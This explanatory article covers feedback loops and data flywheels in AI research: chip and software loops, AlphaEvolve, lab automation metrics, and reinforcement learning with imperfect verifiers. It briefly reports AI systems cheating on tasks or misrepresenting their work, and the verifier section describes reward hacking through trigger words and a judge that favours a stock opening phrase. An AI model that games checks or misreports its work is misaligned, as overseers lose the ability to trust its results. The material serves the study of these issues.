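# Feedback loops in AI research and development, and how their data flywheels differ

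## What are the feedback loops in AI research, and what is a data flywheel?

In a feedback loop, what a system produces later becomes an input to the same system. AI research has several such loops. AI systems write code for the companies that will train their successors, help engineers design the chips those successors will run on, and suggest laboratory experiments whose results may later improve both the chips and the models. A data flywheel is a more specific loop in which using a model produces data, the data improve the model, and the better model produces more or better data.

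Feedback loops are common in technology. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. They see AI as different because of how much of the research it could do itself. As AI systems take over research tasks from people, each advance speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next one.

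The idea goes back to the British mathematician Good (1965), who imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that this outcome is certain. Ideas may become harder to find as research goes on, and a loop may have to wait for people, chips or data that AI does not supply. AI could then go on improving its successors while progress stayed at the same pace or slowed. The claim that a loop exists is therefore different from the claim that it speeds up progress, and the claim that progress could keep accelerating with no growth in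 human labour or chips is much stronger than either.

### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text, images and other material. In pretraining, they feed it to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable connections, and an algorithm changes the strength of those connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Human raters may judge the attempts, or an automatic check may do so for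 mathematics and code. At deployment, the developer makes the model available to users. The developer then studies their feedback and updates the model, often by fine-tuning, further training on selected examples that avoids another pretraining run.

Compute, the calculations that chips perform, limits how large a model a developer can train and on how much data. What the model can learn depends on the quality of the data as well as the amount. Algorithms are the methods of training and running the model, and better ones get more capability out of the same compute. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year and the size of datasets about two and a half times, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. The final training run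 of a released model accounts for only part of a company's compute. Most of the spending goes to research and development, including experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas.

### Chips and software in one unit

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it possible to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 with 1/700 of the compute, a 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency on this measure. The compute needed halved about every nine months, close to the eight months estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

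Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. With last year's algorithms, it would have needed fifteen times last year's compute to get the same capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses an early version of the concept, based on how much the training of 2012 models would have had to be scaled up to reach 2018 capabilities. It estimates that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times over those six years. Effective compute is useful for comparing feedback loops because they act on different factors of the product. Better software raises algorithmic efficiency, while better or more numerous chips raise physical compute.

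Algorithmic efficiency can't be fully captured by a single number, though, because the gain from an innovation can depend on scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, notes that an innovation might reduce the compute needed to train a network by a factor of two at 100,000 parameters (the network's adjustable values) and by a factor of ten at a quadrillion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that innovations which help equally at every scale account for only a minor share of past gains, and that the others need growing compute to show their full benefit. Past efficiency gains came while compute was multiplying, so a feedback loop that runs through software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could not count on the same gains. *GATE* also cautions that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones, a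 difference that measures of effective compute don't capture.

### Four routes from one model to the next

AI can improve the next model directly or through something physical. In the software loop, an AI system produces code, an algorithm, a dataset or a training method, which developers can use on the chips they already have. In the other loops, the output must first become a chip, a factory, a material or a measurement.

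Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. The physical science loop described below extends their scheme.

The software loop can begin when an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own, proposes a change to a training algorithm. The agent tests the change against the old algorithm on small models, using some of the company's experimental compute. If the gain holds up in larger trials, the company adopts the change for its next big training run, which takes about three months at the frontier. The new model is a little better at many things, including proposing changes to training algorithms. The loop is faster for improvements to post-training, because the company can apply them to a model it has already trained.

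In the chip technology loop, an AI system finds a better layout for an AI chip's circuits. The designers test the layout in simulation and send it to a manufacturer, which takes many months to print the chips. A data centre then installs them, which gives the next model more compute for training, and that model helps improve chips further. Forethought includes all the cognitive work of semiconductor research in this loop, and some of that work takes longer to produce better chips. A manufacturer can often start printing a new chip design right away, but when researchers at ASML improve the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, someone has to build the new machines and install them in factories before they can print any chips.

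The chip production loop increases the number of chips, not their quality. In its central case, which is still hypothetical, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories. More factories make more chips, developers use those chips to train better models, and the models design better robots for building factories. A new factory takes years to build, so this loop is slow, at least at first.

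The physical science loop starts with an experiment. An AI system might suggest a compound that should carry heat away from a chip more efficiently, and a laboratory makes the compound and measures it. If the material works, engineers can use it in hardware, and the improvement reaches the next model as better chips or cheaper energy. The measurement itself, even a disappointing one, can also enter the training data of a later model. In an appendix, Forethought place basic materials science within chip technology and data from physical experiments within software. They grant that each "could be separated out" because of its long delays, but they don't separate them because they judge that both contribute little to current AI progress. The separation is still useful for comparing data, because a model can learn from a measurement but not from a chip.

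AI's output also feeds back into its inputs through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips and data. This happens even if people do all the research, so a growing supply of chips doesn't prove that AI is designing or making them.

### How a data flywheel turns

Makers of self-driving cars were early users of data flywheels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which software flags wrong predictions from vehicles in service, annotators relabel those cases, and engineers retrain the model and redeploy it. Each pass through this loop is one turn of the flywheel.

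*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) documents such a cycle at the chipmaker NVIDIA, where employees ask an internal assistant questions. One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has. The system logged the question, the answer, the steps between them and the employee's thumbs-down. When engineers reviewed the thumbs-down cases, they found that a routing model had sent this question to the component that holds regional holiday calendars instead of the one for company policies. They added examples of the kinds of question the router had seen too rarely, fine-tuned a new router and deployed it.

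A data flywheel doesn't need customers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one built into the training of UI-TARS-2, a model that operates computer programs through their windows and buttons. In each cycle, the latest version of the model attempts tasks, a filter sorts the attempts by quality, and the developers use each attempt at whichever stage of training it suits. This flywheel runs on synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model instead of collected from people or the world.

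All these cases need a verifier to tell good outputs from bad ones. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, a simulator, a user or a measurement. If the verifier accepts bad outputs, the next round of training teaches the model to repeat them. Chan and colleagues credit fast, checkable feedback with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. They expect that advances in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Within AI research, too, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with tasks where checking is inexpensive, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new network architectures.

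### Loops without flywheels, and flywheels without acceleration

A feedback loop can exist without a data flywheel. When AI helps design a faster chip, the developer can train a larger model in the same time, which completes the loop, but the chip adds no training data. The same is true of a more efficient training algorithm, although it belongs to the software loop.

A data flywheel can run for a long time without speeding up AI progress. NVIDIA's assistant got better at answering questions from NVIDIA's staff, but that does not improve the next frontier model. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system for detecting risks in online commerce that starts a new round of training whenever its main performance measure falls by 5 per cent. The paper reports that over 90 days each round lifted performance above the previous peak, but much of the work goes into keeping up with adversaries who change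 their methods. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a flywheel for a document-reading model that runs until the gains on benchmarks level off.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* goes further and claims that the growth of capability accelerates because each improved model produces a higher proportion of attempts that pass the check. The rising proportion is plausible, but it does not imply acceleration. A proportion cannot exceed one, so the gains on any fixed set of tasks must eventually flatten out, and the developers need a supply of harder tasks to keep the flywheel useful.

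A small equation from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a related limit visible:

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here D is a firm's stock of effective training data, Q is how much its AI model is used, η (eta) is the rate at which use turns into training signal, and μ (mu) is the rate at which old data lose their value because users' questions change. If use stays constant, the stock stops growing once it reaches ηQ/μ. For example, a firm that gains 100 units of training signal a month and loses a tenth of its stock to ageing each month levels off at 1,000 units. To exceed that, it needs more use, better extraction of training signal, or data that last longer. In the model, a better product also wins its maker a larger share of all use. A strong flywheel may therefore determine which firm leads the market without speeding up progress across the field.

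### Five properties of a flywheel's data

Data flywheels in different fields differ in volume, cost per example, quality of the verifier, delay, and who holds the data. Volume is the number of usable examples, which can be far smaller than the number of recorded uses. For instance, most people who use an assistant never rate its answers, and those who do are more likely to complain than to confirm that an answer was good. Cost per example includes everything needed to produce and check one example. Code with automatic tests needs a little computing time, a corrected label needs an expert's working time, and a laboratory result needs materials and instruments.

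The quality of a verifier depends on how reliably it separates good outputs from bad ones and on how much information its results give. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. A thumbs-down only records that somebody was dissatisfied, and Shukla and colleagues found that even users' added comments sometimes missed the real cause of the problem. Delay is the time from a model's output until the checked result can be used in training. A test suite may take seconds, whereas a chemist has to make a compound before anyone can measure it.

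AI companies are unusually well placed to automate their own research because, as Forethought point out, they have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need. Data on chip research is harder for them to get, because much of the specialised knowledge is held by individual researchers who work elsewhere and pass it on from master to apprentice.

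## How much does AI already contribute to building the next models?

AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build frontier models, and they run many of the experiments. People still choose the research questions and decide which results to trust. It is much less clear how far this speeds up AI progress, because the companies publish figures on how much work AI does but seldom on how much that work improves their models.

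### Choosing what to try

AI has contributed less to choosing research ideas than to carrying them out. Chan and colleagues cite an early proof of concept, an automated system that came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. One of its papers satisfied the peer reviewers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. They also cite evidence that language models can, in some situations, beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

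*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a smaller-scale test of judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unproductive direction, gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both rates overstate how well the models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong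 choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Newer models seem to be getting better at avoiding unproductive directions, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents generate for the company's researchers. This fraction would be small even if agents did much of the planning, because a plan takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

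### Writing the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure covers production code, whereas public estimates of 90 per cent or more from Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code. People may have written less than the remainder, because other automatic tools produced some of the lines not credited to Claude.

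Code that works can still be hard for another engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. A session could therefore count as a success even if the code had a fault that nobody noticed at the time.

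Engineers now have more code to review, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### Running experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 cumulative hours, far more than two people can work in a week. They proposed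 hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

These agents could measure their progress at every step against a fixed score. Research questions usually have no such score, so someone has to decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic considers people better at this for now. It finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use its own judgement to choose goals.

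At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in data starting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's compute also grew greatly over the period, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

### Low-level optimisation

AI's clearest successes are in making existing code run faster. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed up the code while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

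The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The test is more useful for comparing one model with another, or a model with a person, on the same task. The best-documented gains on production systems come from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind.

### AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve improves programs through a process that resembles natural selection. A language model rewrites programs, and an automatic evaluator selects which versions to build on. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that gives each candidate solution one or more scores. If the aim is to find the largest possible graph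 with a certain property, for example, the function runs the program to generate a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the cycle that follows:

1. The controller draws a parent program from a database, along with other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
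3. The language model returns edits, each of which gives a passage of code to find and the code to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, which creates a child program.
5. Evaluators run h on the child, and the controller stores the child in the database with its scores. The cycle then starts again.

In one example, the parent program trains an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model generates an edit that doubles the number of blocks, with the rationale that a larger network would learn more complex features. The edit also replaces the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network's connections. The evaluator then trains the new network and measures its accuracy.

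Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly generates many candidate programs, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally provides a better one. To save compute, evaluators can try each candidate on easy tests first and discard it if it does badly. The search is efficient enough to be practical even when evaluating a single candidate takes about 100 compute-hours. The database keeps a variety of programs because the search could get stuck on a design with no room to improve if every new program descended from the current best one.

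The method has produced new mathematics. In 1969, Volker Strassen published an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, after 15 successive changes to its search program. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

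The engineering results matter more for the software loop. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system's announcement, reports a new scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in the training of Gemini. This made the kernel, the low-level code that performs the operation, 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. In a separate test, it sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by up to 32.5 per cent. On the hardware side, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google verified that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming version of its AI chip,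 the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

The difference between 23 per cent and 1 per cent follows from how little of the training time the kernel takes up. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

time saved = f(1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, f is about 0.05, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would cut training time by only about 5 per cent. A 1 per cent saving is also small compared with the normal pace of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as in the GPT-2 example, it falls by 1 per cent in about four days.

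Still, the result shows a complete feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and made Gemini's training faster. A better Gemini should in turn improve AlphaEvolve, because Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with stronger language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which may matter more in the long run than any one kernel.

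Google has since made wider use of the system. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update from Google DeepMind, describes it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for which data a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. It has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). These are the developer's own accounts, and the May update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. There is outside evidence that the method works without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

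All these systems need an automatic verifier, so AlphaEvolve can't help with a task that requires experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve automates the search for better programs, but much of the skill goes into writing the verifier that scores them, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and working out the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

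### Interpreting the results

Some analysis, such as debugging, has a clear test of success. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days. OpenAI's staff also report that agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

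The agents are not yet reliable at it, though. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. This is a particular problem in analysis, because a researcher who has to check every conclusion may save little time by delegating the analysis.

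### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

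The index describes how people and AI share tasks, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent does not mean that research became 26 times as fast. The index may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If most tasks are already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement in the model can move many of them into AL4 at once. Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which may give outsiders a better view.

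In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

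These figures measure the quantity of AI labour but are weak evidence of its value. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the count. Agents also often need help. OpenAI found that in the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its metrics, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute will remain limited.

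### Share of code, output per person and pace of progress

The share of code written by AI is a weak guide to how productive engineers are. If an engineer writes 100 lines a week and AI adds 400 lines of minor scripts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, AI writes 80 per cent of the code, but the engineer gets hardly any more useful work done. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

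Output per person is closer to what matters, but it is hard to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

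There is good reason to distrust such estimates. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers run by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The researchers randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 per cent longer when they could, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of 2026, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current systems. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helped them, which makes a self-reported fourfold gain weak evidence.

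Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so it did not save that time, though the fixes may still be valuable.

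Even a real gain in output per person may not speed up AI progress by the same factor. If engineering takes up half the time of a research project and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. The other half may be waiting for training runs or deciding what to do next. Similarly, Anthropic's employees now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

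Estimates differ on how much output per person would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes, or about fortyfold if the observed uplift is fourfold. The post's author is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that progress would double if everyone's work became about five times as fast. On that guess, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. The two estimates differ so widely partly because nobody knows how far extra labour can make up for limited experimental compute, which also affects whether the software loop could keep accelerating.

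Direct measures of progress don't show how much AI contributes to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete also began to grow faster that October. Both changes came before Claude Code existed, and Anthropic's output of code per engineer was still flat in 2024, so coding agents can hardly have started the acceleration. Epoch links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to greater use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents may have sped up progress since then, but the 2024 acceleration isn't evidence that they did.

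The choice of benchmarks also affects the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found none in the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

To connect AI's work to the pace of progress, researchers would need to know which improvements in a new model came from AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no systematic reporting by frontier laboratories or leading hardware vendors on this, on how much of their research they have automated, or on how much compute they allocate to experiments that AI directs. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures,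 but they use different measures, so nobody can compare or combine their results. In a rare published case, Google DeepMind traced a 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time to a specific change that AI proposed.

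## How do models produce training data for later models?

A model can help its successors by producing examples for them to learn from, as well as by finding faster kernels or better scheduling rules. Producing examples works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The model attempts many problems, a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

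### From attempts to training data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 math problems and an answer key. A model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the solutions differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program then extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the key.

The simplest way to use the results is to discard the rejected solutions and fine-tune the model on the accepted ones. Since the accepted solutions are ordinary text, the developer can also save them to train later models, including models that never attempted the problems.

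Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) learns from the failures as well. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credit its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps:

1. The model generates a group of solutions to the same problem.
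2. The verifier gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates the solution's advantage, A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. The program adjusts the model's connections so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

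If the verifier accepts 2 of 16 solutions, each accepted one has an advantage of about 2.6 and each rejected one about −0.4. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model. The updated model generates the next group of solutions, which completes one turn of the flywheel.

In both methods, the verifier usually checks only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that training with such checks does not ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or that the reasoning points clearly to one answer. Filtering can therefore pass poor reasoning on to later models along with correct answers.

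Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher, and it doesn't need a verifier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. But somebody had to train BERT first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability and doesn't by itself produce a new one. It can still speed up a flywheel, because a smaller student can make more attempts with the same compute.

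### When wrong solutions pass the check

Even a low verifier error rate can matter when most attempts fail. In the example, the model writes 16,000 solutions. If its success rate is 10 per cent, 1,600 are correct and 14,400 are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. The developer then keeps 1,600 correct solutions and 288 wrong ones, so about 15 per cent of the kept data is wrong.

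For a success rate p and a false-positive rate e, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, the proportion of the kept data that is wrong is

e(1 − p) / (p + e(1 − p))

The table applies this formula to other success rates. Its last column gives the chance that 16 attempts at a problem include at least one success and one failure, assuming the model has the same success rate on every problem and the verifier makes no mistakes.

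| Success rate | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Share of kept data that is wrong | Chance of mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 317 | 66% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 288 | 15% | 81% |
| 50% | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 14,400 | 32 | 0.2% | 81% |
| 99% | 15,840 | 3 | 0.02% | 15% |

As the model improves on a fixed set of problems, the kept data get cleaner, because it produces more correct solutions and fewer wrong ones that the verifier could accept by mistake. If the developer switches to harder problems and the success rate falls back to 10 per cent, the share of kept solutions that are wrong returns to 15 per cent.

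A model that gets 90 per cent of its attempts wrong can still improve by training on data in which 15 per cent of the solutions are wrong. If it learned to reproduce the mix of solutions in the kept data, it would be right about 85 per cent of the time on these problems. The kept solutions are correct more often than the model's attempts overall whenever the verifier accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

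Rad and colleagues derive the same condition for RLVR. They measure a verifier by

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.98. In their mathematical model, accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Random errors slow learning down, but as long as J stays positive they don't change where it ends.

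Experiments support much of this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that raising both error rates from 5 to 30 per cent lowered the best average test reward only from 0.89 to 0.87, though the experiment used a single random seed. Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Slower learning also produces a worse final model when the training budget is limited.

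A developer that knows a verifier's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a verifier that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones. One correction changes the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to about 1.29, and the reward for a rejected answer from 0 to about −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Models trained with such corrections performed almost as well as those trained with error-free rewards.

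Verifier errors that a model can learn to cause are much more dangerous than random ones. If the verifier reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test in which the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In another case, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning. Training against this judge turned 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs into "Thought Process:". The 288 errors in the worked example would do little harm if they were unrelated, but they could teach the model to use a trigger if they shared one.

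Real verifiers seldom have the error rates used in the example. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics accept very few wrong answers but reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an attacker found a code change that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A language model used as a verifier on a mathematics benchmark accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, 78 per cent of the data kept in the worked example would be wrong.

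The verifier's error rate can also rise as the model improves, although the table assumes it stays at 2 per cent. One verifier without reference answers detected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. If this happens during training, a flywheel may need better verifiers as well as harder problems to keep improving the model.

### Finding problems that teach

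A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same reward, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, there is only a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A problem that it solves 99 per cent of the time is just as unlikely to produce mixed results. Filtering, by contrast, keeps solutions to easy problems, but they mostly repeat what the model already does.

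The average success rate can hide this. If the model always solves 100 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the other 900, its success rate is 10 per cent, but it learns nothing from RLVR with a perfect verifier. An imperfect verifier makes the 900 unsolved problems harmful. A verifier that accepts 2 per cent of wrong solutions has a 28 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 16 wrong attempts at a problem. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt has an advantage of 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a mistake.

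Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time. One way to get them is self-play, in which one copy of the model writes problems and another tries to solve them. The first copy gets the highest reward when the second succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so it has to write harder problems as the second improves.

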